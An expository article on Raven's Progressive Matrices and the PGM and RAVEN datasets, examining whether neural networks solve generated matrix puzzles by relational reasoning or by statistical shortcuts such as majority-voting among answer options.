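# Do computer-generated matrix reasoning tests measure relational reasoning or reward statistical shortcuts?

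## What matrix reasoning tests ask and how computers generate them

Raven's Progressive Matrices are non-verbal intelligence tests that the British psychologist John Raven began to develop in the 1930s. Each item shows a pattern of simple geometric figures with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. Computer scientists have written programs to solve such items since the 1960s. Since about 2018 they have also trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights) on puzzles of the same form, which other programs generate in bulk. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) surveys this work and reports that some networks outscore people on the simpler collections of puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether such networks have learned the relations between the figures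 or have picked up other regularities in the puzzles that predict the right answer.

### One item, solved

The usual item in this research is a three-by-three grid. Eight cells contain figures, called context panels, and the bottom right cell is empty. Eight answer options appear below the grid, one correct and seven wrong ones called distractors. Random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time.

*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes an easy example. Every context panel contains a shape with lines in it. The top row has a diamond, a square and a triangle, and the rows below repeat these shapes in a different order. Each row also has one panel with dark lines, one with striped lines and one with clear lines. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and oblique in the bottom row.

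A solver first sees that the top row has three different shapes, then checks that the middle row has the same three. The bottom row has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing panel needs a square. The bottom row already has striped lines and clear lines, so the missing panel's lines must be dark. Line direction does not change within a row, so they must also be oblique. Only one option is a square with dark oblique lines. Two of the distractors are squares with the wrong lines, and a person who worked out only the shapes might choose either.

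Shape, line texture and line direction are attributes, properties that can vary between panels. A rule is the relation an attribute follows along a row or column. This item has three rules. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule cover almost all the items in Raven's Advanced test, the version for higher-ability adults.

| Rule type | What holds along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
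| Constant in a row | The attribute keeps one value, which changes from row to row | Vertical lines in the top row, horizontal in the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | The attribute rises or falls from each panel to the next | One black square, then two, then three |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Adding or subtracting the figures in two panels gives the third | A left half and a right half make a whole |
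| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each, in any order | Diamond, square, triangle |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two panels and is absent from the other | A vertical line in the outer panels only |

A row of the last type also obeys the logical relation XOR (exclusive or), in which the line appears in the third panel exactly when it appears in one of the first two but not both. Rows that can be described in two ways are fairly common. For example, an arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock across a row shows both three distributed values and a steady rotation of 120 degrees.

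### Why psychologists use them

Raven studied with Charles Spearman, who had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this correlation to a single general factor, *g*. Yang and Kunda (2023) explain in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that Raven designed the matrices to measure one component of *g*, the capacity to make sense of confusing material, which Spearman called eductive ability. Raven also had practical reasons for the format. His study of intellectual disability required testing parents and children in homes, schools and noisy workplaces. Some of them could not read, and a full intelligence test took hours.

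Scores on matrix reasoning tests correlate with scores on other tests of complex reasoning, including verbal and numerical ones. Raven's test is at the centre of a map of ability tests that Richard Snow and two co-workers drew from such correlations. These correlations make the scores interesting, since completing grids of diamonds is not useful in itself.

To find out how people solve the items, Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements and spoken thoughts of 12 students on 34 problems. The students compared neighbouring panels in pairs and named the rules one at a time, typically several seconds apart. The number of rules in an item, not counting constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates. The researchers inferred that the items are hard partly because people must keep track of goals and intermediate results while looking for the next rule. A second experiment,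 with 45 students, supports this interpretation. Errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, even though the researchers had already taught the students the puzzle's strategy, leaving little to discover.

### From rules to pictures

Raven's Standard test has 60 items, far too few to train a neural network. A generator can produce as many as a researcher wants by choosing the rules first and then drawing pictures that follow them, the reverse of what a solver does. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) made the PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices) dataset this way in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*.

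Their program first draws between one and four rules at random. Each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, such as a progression in the colour of shapes. The program then draws values that obey the rules. For a progression in colour, it might choose three of the ten available grey levels and put them in increasing order. It either holds attributes outside the rules fixed, so that every shape in the grid has the same size, for example, or varies them at random to distract the solver, provided that the random values do not accidentally create another rule. The result is a symbolic description of the item, which the program then renders as pixel images.

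A generator also has to supply the distractors before rendering. They determine whether the item has a single answer and whether a solver needs every rule to find it. *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Wang and Su, 2015) expresses these requirements in logic for an earlier generator of tests for people. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sets of constraints that the first and second rows satisfy. The item's constraints are those the rows share, *C* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂. In a well-formed item, *C* is non-empty and exactly one answer option satisfies all of it. For every proper subset of *C*, more than one option satisfies that subset, so a person who overlooks a rule is left with at least two candidates.

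The program builds distractors only for the sets of rules that leave out a single rule. An option that satisfies one of these sets also satisfies every smaller set within it, so the program doesn't have to build distractors for every subset, which would be slow. For each set, it copies the correct panel and changes the one attribute that the omitted rule governs. With three rules, it makes three variants per rule, nine in all, and drops two at random to leave seven.

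This procedure's guarantee holds for a solver who works from the grid, but the conditions don't limit what a solver could learn by ignoring the grid and comparing the options with one another.

Generating items by computer also changes what makes an answer correct. Raven's instructions do not define the right completion, and with enough ingenuity a person could defend almost any option. Barrett and colleagues point out that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. In a generated item, the right answer is the one that fits the rules the program sampled, and solving the item means recovering those rules.

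### How developers check tests for people

Generators for human testing are much older than PGM. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) traces them back to 1986, when Hornke and Habon had university students write 648 items by following a fixed procedure. The students chose rules from a list and decided whether each ran along rows or columns and how to combine them visually, for instance by giving each rule its own shape or applying several rules to the same shape. When people attempted the items, the cognitive operations behind these choices explained roughly 40% of the differences in difficulty.

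Developers of human tests routinely run that kind of trial, and up to half of all hand-written items may fail it. Error rates from 2,256 British adults guided the selection and ordering of items in later versions of Raven's Advanced test, and the 1962 revision dropped 12 of 48 items because they added nothing to the spread of scores. In a smaller check, Wang and Su gave 24 volunteers 30 of Raven's items and 30 generated ones. They found error rates equivalent within a margin that they estimated by splitting Raven's own items into halves. The margin was about 9 percentage points for items with one rule but about 24 for items with three rules, wide enough that quite different items could pass as equivalent. They left distracting attributes out of this comparison, and when they added them, people made significantly more errors on items with one or two rules.

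Matching difficulty does not show what the items measure. To test whether they measure what they are meant to, which is called validity, developers use evidence from outside the test. Scores on a general intelligence test should correlate with scores on other cognitive tests, and scores on a recruitment test with later job performance. Validity also depends on how an examiner gives the test. Yang and Kunda stress that in every version of the procedure, the examiner says which option completes the sample item but never explains why. Working out what kind of pattern to look for is part of what the test measures, so an explanation would undermine its validity.

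People who build datasets for neural networks adopted the item format and much of the method for generating items, but they have usually paid less attention to these checks, as Yang and colleagues observe.

### Where a shortcut can sit

To solve an item by its relations, the solver has to decide which figures in neighbouring panels correspond, find the relation that each attribute follows in the two complete rows, use it to work out the missing values in the incomplete row, and look for an option with those values. The relation should also be separable from the attribute that follows it. A steady increase is the same relation whether it is in the number of shapes, their size or their shade.

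A shortcut is a regularity in a dataset that lets a solver answer correctly without the reasoning the test was meant to require. It can arise from the answer options, incidental features of the context panels, or the narrow range of rules and values that training and test items share.

Psychologists knew from their own tests that answer options can reveal the correct response. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, state that most matrix tests let people find it by eliminating distractors on superficial features. They designed the HeiQ's options to defeat a counting strategy. A person using this strategy can ignore the grid, tally how often each feature occurs among the options, and choose the option with the most common features. Małkiński and Mańdziuk suspect that a similar bias is behind the superhuman scores on RAVEN, another dataset for neural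 networks.

Context panels can give answers away even in Raven's own booklets. A solver can answer the first few items of the Advanced test by extending the lines around the gap into it and choosing the option that fits. Wang and Su left four items out of their comparison because those items did not require reasoning. Generated items could give answers away more subtly. If every progression in a collection increases from left to right, the missing panel will be larger, darker or fuller than the panel beside it, and a solver could rule out several options without looking at the rows above.

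The narrow range of rules and values is harder to recognise as a shortcut. PGM has only 29 possible combinations of relation, object and attribute. In an ordinary division of the data, test items are new as pictures but use the same combinations as the training items, so a network could in principle succeed with a separate detector for each combination. A detector for increasing greyness in shapes seems to be a small piece of relational reasoning, so whether the detectors amount to a shortcut depends on the claim being made. Success with them supports the claim that a network can solve PGM items, but not the claim that it has learned what a progression is. Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who can apply XOR to the colours of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colours of shapes. They concede that human transfer also has limits, since the same person might be unsure what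 XOR of two sizes could mean.

### What a score stands for

Performance is the score, and competence is the ability that the score is supposed to indicate. A high score may reflect competence in relational reasoning, meaning that the network found the rules in the context panels and applied them. The network may instead have used one or more shortcuts, in which case its accuracy would fall on items without them. Intermediate cases are likely, because a network can use relations on some items and shortcuts on others.

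Low scores are also ambiguous. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a student may find each rule in an item and still fail because there are too many to keep in mind. Some errors on the last items of the Advanced test come from people who ran out of time. A network could fail on unfamiliar sizes or shades because of how it processes the images, before any reasoning about relations begins.

Decades of validation support inferring people's competence from their performance on these tests, but Yang and Kunda argue that this support does not extend to machines. "Intelligence" refers to whatever makes human scores on many different tasks rise and fall together, and a program that matches people on one of those tasks need not share the underlying cause. Human tests are also short and varied, with few repeated figures and an even spread of difficulty, properties that datasets for training networks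 seldom have.

People and networks differ even more in how they prepare. A person sees a sample item or two and then meets a few dozen problems that the publisher has kept secret. A network trains on 42,000 items for RAVEN or 1.2 million for PGM, all from the same generator as the test. In human testing, such preparation would invalidate the result. Publishers worry about far less preparation than that. In 1998 they issued parallel versions of two of Raven's tests because people might have been coached or might have memorised answers. Barrett and colleagues declined to report a human baseline for PGM because they thought the comparison would mislead. In their informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often could not cope with all the questions, so practice evidently helps people a lot too.

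On Yang and Kunda's account, an intelligence test measures a person's ability to learn, using items of increasing difficulty. To test networks in a similar way, they would replace each item with a whole learning task, meaning a set of training items and a set of test items that differ from them by a known amount. The larger the difference, the harder the task. Barrett and colleagues had already defended the use of matrices for machines on similar grounds. They suggest that one could train a network on progressions in number and size, and test it only on progressions in shade. If the answer options contained no clues to the correct answer, a high score would be hard to explain unless the network had learned something about increase that did not depend on the attribute.

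## The PGM dataset and its answer-only test

Barrett and colleagues looked for such clues in PGM by training a network on the answer options alone, without the grid. It answered 22.4% of test items correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Their best network, which received the whole item, scored 62.6%. The difference is evidence that the best network used the grid, but it could have done so without working out the rules.

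### Relations, objects and attributes

Barrett and colleagues write each of PGM's rules as a triple [*r*, *o*, *a*] of relation, object and attribute, such as [progression, shape, colour]. Five relations, two kinds of object and five attributes would give 50 triples, but some make no sense. Lines have no size in PGM, and line types, such as vertical lines and circles, have no order, so line type cannot progress. The generator uses the remaining 29.

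| Object | Attribute | Possible values | Relations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Size | 10 | All five |
| Shape | Colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Shape | Type | 7, from circle to star | All five |
| Shape | Number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union |
| Shape | Position | 9 | XOR, OR, AND |
| Line | Colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Line | Type | 6, such as vertical or diamond | All except progression |

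In PGM, the distribution of three values is called consistent union. OR, AND and XOR treat a panel as a set of features. Suppose the first panel in a row contains a vertical line and a circle, and the second contains a circle and a diamond. Under OR, the third panel contains all three figures. Under AND, it contains only the circle, and under XOR, it contains the vertical line and the diamond. Yang and Kunda compare PGM's relations with the five that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's Advanced test, and conclude that only AND is really new.

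Shapes occupy cells in a small three-by-three grid inside each panel. Line drawings span the whole panel and can appear beneath the shapes. The two layers follow separate rules, which may run along rows or down columns. No item has rules for both the number and the position of shapes, because changing which cells are occupied can change the number of shapes. *Slot Abstractors* (2024), which still uses PGM as a benchmark, puts the maximum at 16 objects per panel, or 144 across the nine panels of a completed matrix.

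A PGM item can have up to four rules, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk report an average of 1.37. Since every item has at least one rule, at most 37% of items can have more than one. PGM scores therefore mostly reflect performance on single-rule items, whereas Carpenter and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of Raven's test to the number of rules a person must handle at once.

The neutral split has 1.2 million items for training, 20,000 for choosing between versions of a network during development, and 200,000 for the final test. All three sets draw on the same 29 triples. Seven other splits keep particular values, triples or combinations out of training.

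### How the Wild Relation Network scores an option

The network that scored 62.6% is the Wild Relation Network, or WReN. Barrett and colleagues named it after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. It fills the gap in the grid with one answer option, gives the result a score, and repeats this for the other seven. The score for option *k* is

*s*ₖ = *f*( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ), with *y* and *z* ranging over {*x*₁, …, *x*₈, *c*ₖ}.

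Here *x*₁ to *x*₈ stand for the context panels and *c*ₖ for the option. Each is a vector, a list of numbers that a small image-processing network computes from the panel's pixels, with a label added to mark the panel's place in the grid. The function *g* is another small network that takes two of these vectors and produces a new one, which can represent how the two panels are related. WReN adds up the results for all pairs, and a third network, *f*, turns the total into a score for the option. The softmax function then converts the eight options' scores into probabilities, and WReN picks the option with the highest. Training adjusts all three networks together, and the only feedback is which option was correct. Nobody specifies what *g* should detect.

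Read literally, the formula covers 81 ordered pairs of panels, including each panel paired with itself. Sixty-four of these pairs contain only context panels and are the same for every option, so the totals for two options differ only in the 17 terms that contain the option.

This design suits rules that can be detected by comparing two panels. It suits XOR less well, because the third panel depends jointly on the first two, and *f* has to recover that dependence from a sum over pairs. XOR was WReN's weakest relation on single-rule items, at 53.2%. But accuracy was nearly as low on progression, at 55.4%, even though progression can be detected by comparing two panels, so the pairwise design probably explains little of the difficulty.

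WReN also never compares the options with one another. In *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020) distinguish networks that score each option separately from networks that receive all eight at once. Only the second kind can count features across the options and choose the most typical one.

### Scores on the neutral split

Barrett and colleagues compared WReN with several standard designs. A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over an image to detect local patterns. ResNet-50 is a much deeper CNN, widely used for recognising photographs. An LSTM processes its inputs in sequence and carries information from one to the next. Wild-ResNet is a ResNet that scores one option at a time, as WReN does.

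| Network | What it receives | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WReN | Context and one option | 62.6% |
| Wild-ResNet | Context and one option | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Context and all options | 42.0% |
| LSTM | Context and all options, in sequence | 35.8% |
| CNN | Context and all options | 33.0% |
| Answer-only ResNet-50 | All options, no context | 22.4% |
| Guessing | Nothing | 12.5% |

Wild-ResNet and WReN receive the same panels, so the 14.6-point gap between them comes from how they process those panels. The most obvious explanation is that WReN explicitly compares pairs of panels.

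In 2017, Hoshen and Werman trained a CNN to complete single rows or columns of Raven-style figures, and it learned relations such as rotation and reflection. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) notes that a CNN does only slightly better on PGM than a network that is not given the question, and suggests that the 2017 puzzles may have been lacking in some way.

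Irrelevant variation lowered WReN's accuracy, which rose from 62.6% to 78.3% when Barrett and colleagues held the attributes outside the rules constant instead of varying them at random. Accuracy also fell with additional rules, from 68.5% with one rule to 51.1% with two and 44.5% with three, but it rose to 48.4% with four. The researchers suggest that a fourth rule adds evidence for the right option as well as complexity.

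Later networks did far better. Benny and colleagues' network, MRNet, examines each panel at three levels of detail. It reached 93.4% on the neutral split, also while scoring one option at a time. By 2020, low scores on ordinary PGM items were no longer good evidence that neural networks cannot solve matrices.

### What the answer options gave away

In *Convergence principles*, published decades before PGM, White and Zammarelli (1981) set out three formal principles for deducing the correct answer from the options alone. They applied the principles to two intelligence tests and reported an experiment that supported their hypothesis.

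Barrett and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to pick the correct answer from each item's eight options without seeing the grid. They call such a model context-blind. It scored 22.4% on new items, above the 12.5% expected by chance, so the options alone carry some information about the answer.

The leak was uneven. The next table gives results for single-rule items, where the two networks averaged 68.5% and 23.6%.

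| Items with a rule on or of the type | WReN | Answer-only ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| Consistent union | 60.1% | 28.0% |
| XOR | 53.2% | 20.2% |
| AND | 63.2% | 17.2% |
| Progression | 55.4% | 15.7% |
| Type | 61.0% | 28.1% |
| Position | 77.3% | 27.5% |
| Colour | 58.9% | 18.7% |
| Number | 80.1% | 18.1% |
| Size | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| Lines | 78.3% | 27.5% |
| Shapes | 46.2% | 18.6% |

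Barrett and colleagues do not explain why the answer choices alone reveal the correct answer more for some rules than for others. They also do not describe how they made the distractors, and Yang and Kunda note that the generator's code is not public, so any explanation is inference.

The three logical relations are the easiest to compare because they apply to exactly the same attributes. Unless the generator pairs them with those attributes at different rates, the gap between OR and AND must come from the relations themselves. The network may have learned to prefer full panels. Correct answers tend to be full for OR, which combines everything in two panels, sparse for AND, which keeps only what the two panels share, and usually somewhere in between for XOR. Without the grid, the network often cannot identify which relation an item uses, so a general preference for full panels would help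 it on OR items and hurt it on AND items. The scores fit this explanation, at 30.1% for OR, 20.2% for XOR and 17.2% for AND. Counting how often the network picks the fullest option on AND items could test it.

Line type may explain part of the gap between consistent union and progression, but something else probably contributes. Consistent union applies to line type and progression does not, and items about lines leak more. However, only one of the six triples that use consistent union involves line type. If the triples were equally common and the other five leaked as little as progression does, the answer-only network would need to score about 90% on the line-type triple for consistent union to average 28.0%.

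Benny and colleagues repeated the answer-only test with a smaller ResNet, which scored 18.6% overall, 33.8% on items with rules about lines and 14.7% on items with rules about shapes. They judge that PGM passes. They accept a score slightly above chance because distractors have to resemble the right answer, or a solver who saw the grid could reject them too easily, and this resemblance can carry some information. The argument is reasonable for the overall score but less convincing for the line items, where the network was right more than two and a half times as often as random guessing would be.

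The two answer-only scores also show that the result depends on the network. A low score may mean that the options contain little information about the answer, or that the network failed to pick up the information they do contain. An answer-only test can therefore prove that the options give away information about the answer, but it gives only a minimum for how much.

In another experiment, Barrett and colleagues trained networks to name the relations, objects and attributes in each item as well as to choose an answer. This raised WReN's score to 76.9% but lowered the answer-only network's score from 22.4% to 13.5%, barely above chance. The options had not changed, so the leak was still there. A plausible explanation, though not one the researchers give, is that the answer-only network probably could not learn to name the rules without access to the matrix. Because the naming task carried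 ten times the weight of the answer in training, it may have kept the network from learning as much about the options.

### Correcting for guesses

A score of 22.4% does not mean that the options gave away 22.4% of the answers, because some correct choices are lucky. Suppose the network knows the answer to a fraction *p* of the items and guesses on the rest, with one chance in eight of being right. Its accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. Setting this equal to 0.224 and solving gives

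*p* = (0.224 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.113.

On this calculation the options reveal the answer to 11.3% of the items. The same correction turns WReN's 62.6% into 57.3%.

The calculation assumes that a network either can identify the answer or picks at random from all eight options. But a network might be able to rule out some options without identifying the answer. If it always ruled out exactly three wrong options and picked at random from the rest, it would be right 20% of the time, and if it ruled out four, 25%. So a network could score 22.4% without identifying a single answer, by ruling out three or four wrong options on every item. Similarly, WReN would reach about 62.5% if it solved a quarter of the items and narrowed the others to two options.

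### What WReN's lead establishes

WReN's 40-point lead over the answer-only network may reflect both its access to the grid and its better design. ResNet-50 allows a cleaner comparison because Barrett and colleagues trained it both with and without the grid. It scored 42.0% with the grid and 22.4% without it, a difference of 19.6 points. Benny and colleagues found a similar difference with a smaller ResNet, which scored 41.1% with the grid and 18.6% without it.

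The evidence that WReN uses the grid is even stronger. WReN cannot compare options, so it cannot use clues that depend on comparing them. It also does well where the options reveal little. Its accuracy is almost the same on AND as on OR, although the answer-only network did much worse on AND. It scores highest on number, at 80.1%, where the answer-only network scored only 18.1%. A network that relied on the leak would not produce this pattern. The exception is size, where WReN's 26.4% is only about ten points above the answer-only score. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network could not detect small differences in size.

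However, the difference between the two scores is not the share of items that WReN solved by reasoning, because the grid contains its own shortcuts, and removing the grid removes those along with the rules. PGM has at least one possible shortcut of this kind. Its progressions always increase, so a network could discard any option that does not exceed the neighbouring panel. How many options it could discard depends on how the distractors were constructed, which is unknown. Pallentin and colleagues contrast this kind of elimination in people with constructive matching, in which a person works out the missing panel first and then looks for it among the options.

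A model could also achieve this lead by learning a separate detector for each of the 29 triples. Benny and colleagues reported scores on individual triples for a version of MRNet trained without a refinement they later added. It scored 100% on progressions in the number of shapes and in the colour of lines, and 96.5% on progressions in the size of shapes. On progressions in the colour of shapes it scored 14.8%, close to guessing, although its training data included them. Whatever it had learned about increases in the other attributes did not help it with shape colour. The images contained enough information to solve these items, since MRNet scored 91.5% on them with the refinement.

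That result seems to be evidence against the network having a general concept of progression, but the rest of the breakdown shows that performance depended much more on the attribute than on the relation. The same version of MRNet scored between 14.8% and 17.3% on every type of relation in the colour of shapes, and at least 96.9% on every type in the colour of lines. Benny and colleagues also found that the network learned in bursts. It did not improve on line colour until about 500,000 training steps, then mastered both progression and consistent union within another 50,000. Perhaps the hard part was learning to read an attribute from the pixels, after which the network could apply a relation it already had. Or perhaps it learned new detectors quickly once it could read the attribute. The neutral split cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every triple in the test also appears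 in training.

### The researchers' conclusion and the human results

Barrett and colleagues conclude, with what they call important caveats, that neural networks "can indeed learn to infer and apply abstract reasoning principles". They argue that WReN had to detect logical operations and progressions in the pixels to solve the items. The neutral scores do not quite show that it had to, given the alternatives just described. The researchers also think it highly unlikely that WReN solves matrices as successful people do. It had seen a small number of relations and values over hundreds of thousands of very similar items.

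In an article accompanying the work, Barrett and colleagues explain how the networks differ from people. A person may have learned about progressions by watching plants grow, studying addition or tracking interest in a bank account, and a matrix test checks whether the person can apply the idea to unfamiliar figures. The networks had no such experience, and the neutral split requires much less transfer.

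The researchers tested people on PGM only informally, with 18 items from the neutral split. Eleven had one rule, six had two and one had three. To make the items readable, the researchers used four clearly different shades and sizes instead of ten. Experienced participants could score above 80%, but newcomers "would often fail to answer all the questions", which could mean they got some items wrong or all of them.

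Yang and Kunda take the bleaker reading, that newcomers failed almost everything, and base an objection on it. Psychologists often distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to see complex relationships without relying on a stored answer, from crystallized intelligence, the habits of judgement built up in a particular field. Raven's test is supposed to measure something close to fluid intelligence. A test that practised people pass and newcomers fail looks more like a measure of crystallized intelligence, or of learned skill. In their earlier review, Yang and colleagues made a related complaint, that PGM divides people too sharply and gives information about only a narrow range of ability.

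The objection has some force, but the evidence for it is thin. Barrett and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how they were recruited or what the newcomers scored. The experienced participants may also have been better reasoners to begin with, for example if they were colleagues of the researchers. Practice raises scores on Raven's own test too, so a benefit from practice does not by itself disqualify PGM. A large benefit, measured in the same people before and after practice, would count against it. The 80% also cannot be compared with WReN's 62.6%, because people saw easier versions of the items.

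If the objection is right, it applies even more to networks, which practise far more than any person. Yang and Kunda say that such training prepares a network for a very restricted set of problems, while people with little or no training do well across the whole range of matrix puzzles. This claim about people seems to conflict with their reading of the human results, in which untrained people fail at PGM. Either PGM lies outside the range that people handle easily, or the untrained people did better than Yang and Kunda suppose.

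## RAVEN: how the wrong options revealed the right one

The answer options in RAVEN (Relational and Analogical Visual Reasoning) reveal far more about the correct answer than those in PGM. Chi Zhang and four colleagues released RAVEN in 2019, a year after PGM. Barrett and colleagues had published an answer-only test with PGM, but Benny and colleagues point out that RAVEN came out without one. For about a year, researchers ranked networks by their RAVEN scores, and one network outscored people. Two groups then independently found that a solver could pick the right option without looking at the grid.

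### Seven layouts and a rule for every attribute

RAVEN arranges figures in more ways than PGM does. Yang and Kunda, who read the generator's source code, describe seven fixed layouts. A panel may have one figure in the centre, up to four in a two-by-two grid, or up to nine in a three-by-three grid. Two figures may stand side by side or one above the other. In the remaining two layouts, a large figure surrounds either one small figure or a two-by-two grid of them. Each layout has 10,000 items. Of the total 70,000, 42,000 are for training, 14,000 for validation during development and 14,000 for the final test.

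The rules always run along rows. They are constant, progression, distribution of three values, and arithmetic, in which the third value is the sum or difference of the first two. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020) give an example whose first row has one, two and three circles, which could be a progression or an addition. The second row has two, three and five circles, so only addition fits both rows. A third row that begins with two and two circles must therefore end with four.

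The main attributes (type, size, colour, and either number or position) each follow a rule. Layouts with two parts have a separate set of four rules for each part. Three layouts therefore have four rules and four have eight, for an average of (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report the same average and compare it with PGM's 1.37. The comparison overstates the difference, because RAVEN counts "constant" as a rule and PGM does not. Where a layout allows only one figure, the rule for number and position must be constant.

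### One change per distractor

The generator makes each distractor by copying the correct panel and changing one attribute, much as Wang and Su's program did. Yang and Kunda note that this design seemed demanding because a solver has to find every rule to be sure of the answer.

Distractors that closely resemble the answer make the test harder for a solver that works from the grid, and Benny and colleagues measured by how much. A ResNet that scores one option at a time reached 40.4% accuracy on RAVEN, 82.9% when the distractors were random panels of the same kind as the correct one, and 94.4% when they were random panels of any kind.

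RAVEN's wrong options each change one attribute of the right answer, which makes the test easier for a solver who ignores the grid. Benny and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man was published. The options are August 1789 in France, November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France, and August 1789 in Italy. Someone who knows only the year still has three candidates. But someone who knows no history can notice that August, 1789 and France each appear three times, and choose the option that combines them. Adding more wrong options of this kind makes the pattern clearer.

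### Finding the answer by majority vote

Suppose the correct panel in a RAVEN item is a pentagon of size 3 and colour 5. Two distractors change the type, two the size and three the colour. The last column of the table gives the total number of attribute differences between each option and the other seven.

| Option | Type | Size | Colour | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pentagon | 3 | 5 | 7 |
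| Distractor 1 | Triangle | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Distractor 2 | Circle | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Distractor 3 | Pentagon | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Distractor 4 | Pentagon | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Distractor 5 | Pentagon | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Distractor 6 | Pentagon | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Distractor 7 | Pentagon | 3 | 9 | 11 |

Six of the eight options are pentagons, six have size 3 and five have colour 5. A solver can find the correct panel by taking the most common value of each attribute, without knowing any of the rules. Hu and colleagues found the same counts in the RAVEN item they use to explain the flaw.

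The vote works for almost any mixture of changes. If *n* distractors change an attribute, its correct value appears 8 − *n* times. Each wrong value appears only once, since two distractors with the same wrong value would be identical. The correct option differs from each of the others in one attribute, so its total is always 7. A distractor differs in one attribute from the correct option and from the *n* − 1 distractors that change the same attribute, and in two attributes from the remaining 7 − *n*. Its total is

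1 + (*n* − 1) + 2(7 − *n*) = 14 − *n*.

This is larger than 7 unless all seven distractors change the same attribute.

The vote would work on Wang and Su's items too, but people who are never told which answers were right have little chance of discovering it by trial and error. A network trained on RAVEN, however, is given the right answer to every training item, and the same pattern helps on nearly all of them.

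### Networks that never saw the grid

Both groups trained networks on the options alone. In Hu and colleagues' test, a ResNet scored 71.9% without the grid and 53.4% with it. CoPINet, a network built to compare options, scored 94.2% without the grid and 91.4% with it. Benny and colleagues' ResNet scored 80.2% without the grid and 72.5% with it. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) repeated the options-only test on CoPINet in *The Scattering Compositional Learner* and obtained 95.0%. The options-only score on PGM had been 22.4%.

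In all these comparisons, the network did better with less information, probably because the grid adds nothing to a count of features among the options. A network that relies on this count has to learn to ignore the grid's eight images out of the sixteen it receives, and 42,000 items may be too few to learn that completely.

These results show that ordinary networks can learn to identify the correct answer from RAVEN's options alone. A network trained on whole items may not have relied on the options in this way, because it could also learn from the matrix, while an answer-only network was trained only on the options.

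### CoPINet's contrast module

The five researchers who made RAVEN also built CoPINet, together with the psychologist Hongjing Lu. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, took the idea from research on teaching, which finds that people learn a concept better when they compare contrasting examples. The network completes the grid with each option in turn and computes a set of features for each completed grid. It then subtracts what the eight completed grids have in common. If *F*ₖ stands for the features with option *k* in place, the contrast module computes

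*F*ₖ − *h*(*F*₁ + … + *F*₈),

where *h* is a small function that the network learns. The purpose was to bring out what distinguishes each option.

On RAVEN this is very close to a majority vote. The eight completed grids have the same context panels and differ only in the option, so their sum contains information about the average option. The option that differs least from the others in total is also the nearest to the average, at least if the features record each attribute value separately. A network could therefore find the right answer by choosing the option with the smallest remainder after the subtraction. Nobody designed it to do this, but training rewards any method that produces correct answers.

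With hindsight, Zhang and colleagues' own results contained hints of the problem. In a simplified version of CoPINet, removing the contrast module cut accuracy on RAVEN from 86.2% to 20.8%, which they took as a sign that contrasting is crucial to reasoning in machines as well as in people. On PGM, where the options reveal much less about the answer, removing the same module cut accuracy only from 51.0% to 42.1%. CoPINet also learned RAVEN from far fewer items. It scored 44.5% after training on 658, while on PGM it took 300,000 to reach 43.9%. A network should need few examples to learn a single counting method that works for nearly every item, but more to reason from the grid, because it then has to learn each kind of rule.

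Hu and colleagues then kept RAVEN's grids but rebalanced the options so that the correct values were no longer in the majority. Trained from scratch on this version, CoPINet scored 46.1%, down 45 points. Its answer-only score fell to 14.2%, so much of its remaining accuracy depended on the grid. Hu and colleagues' own network, SRAN, had trailed CoPINet by 31 points on the original options but led it by 15 on the rebalanced ones.

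### Which networks used the shortcut

The 46.1% comes from a newly trained network, so it does not directly show how the original CoPINet chose its answers. A more direct test would give the rebalanced options to a network already trained on RAVEN. The fall is still strong evidence that the original network was not working from the rules. The grids and rules are the same in both versions, and many of the new distractors differ from the correct panel in two or three attributes, so a solver who knows the rules can reject them more easily. A network that worked from the rules should therefore have done at least as well as before.

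Some networks did use this shortcut. The next table compares scores on the original options with scores after retraining on the rebalanced ones. LEN, a 2019 network, feeds a summary of all sixteen panels into its comparisons. SCL is the Scattering Compositional Learner of Wu and colleagues.

| Network | How it treats the options | RAVEN | Rebalanced options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | Together | 91.4% | 46.1% |
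| LEN | Together | 72.9% | 41.4% |
| ResNet | Together | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| SRAN | One at a time | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| SCL | One at a time | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| WReN | One at a time | 14.7% | 23.8% |

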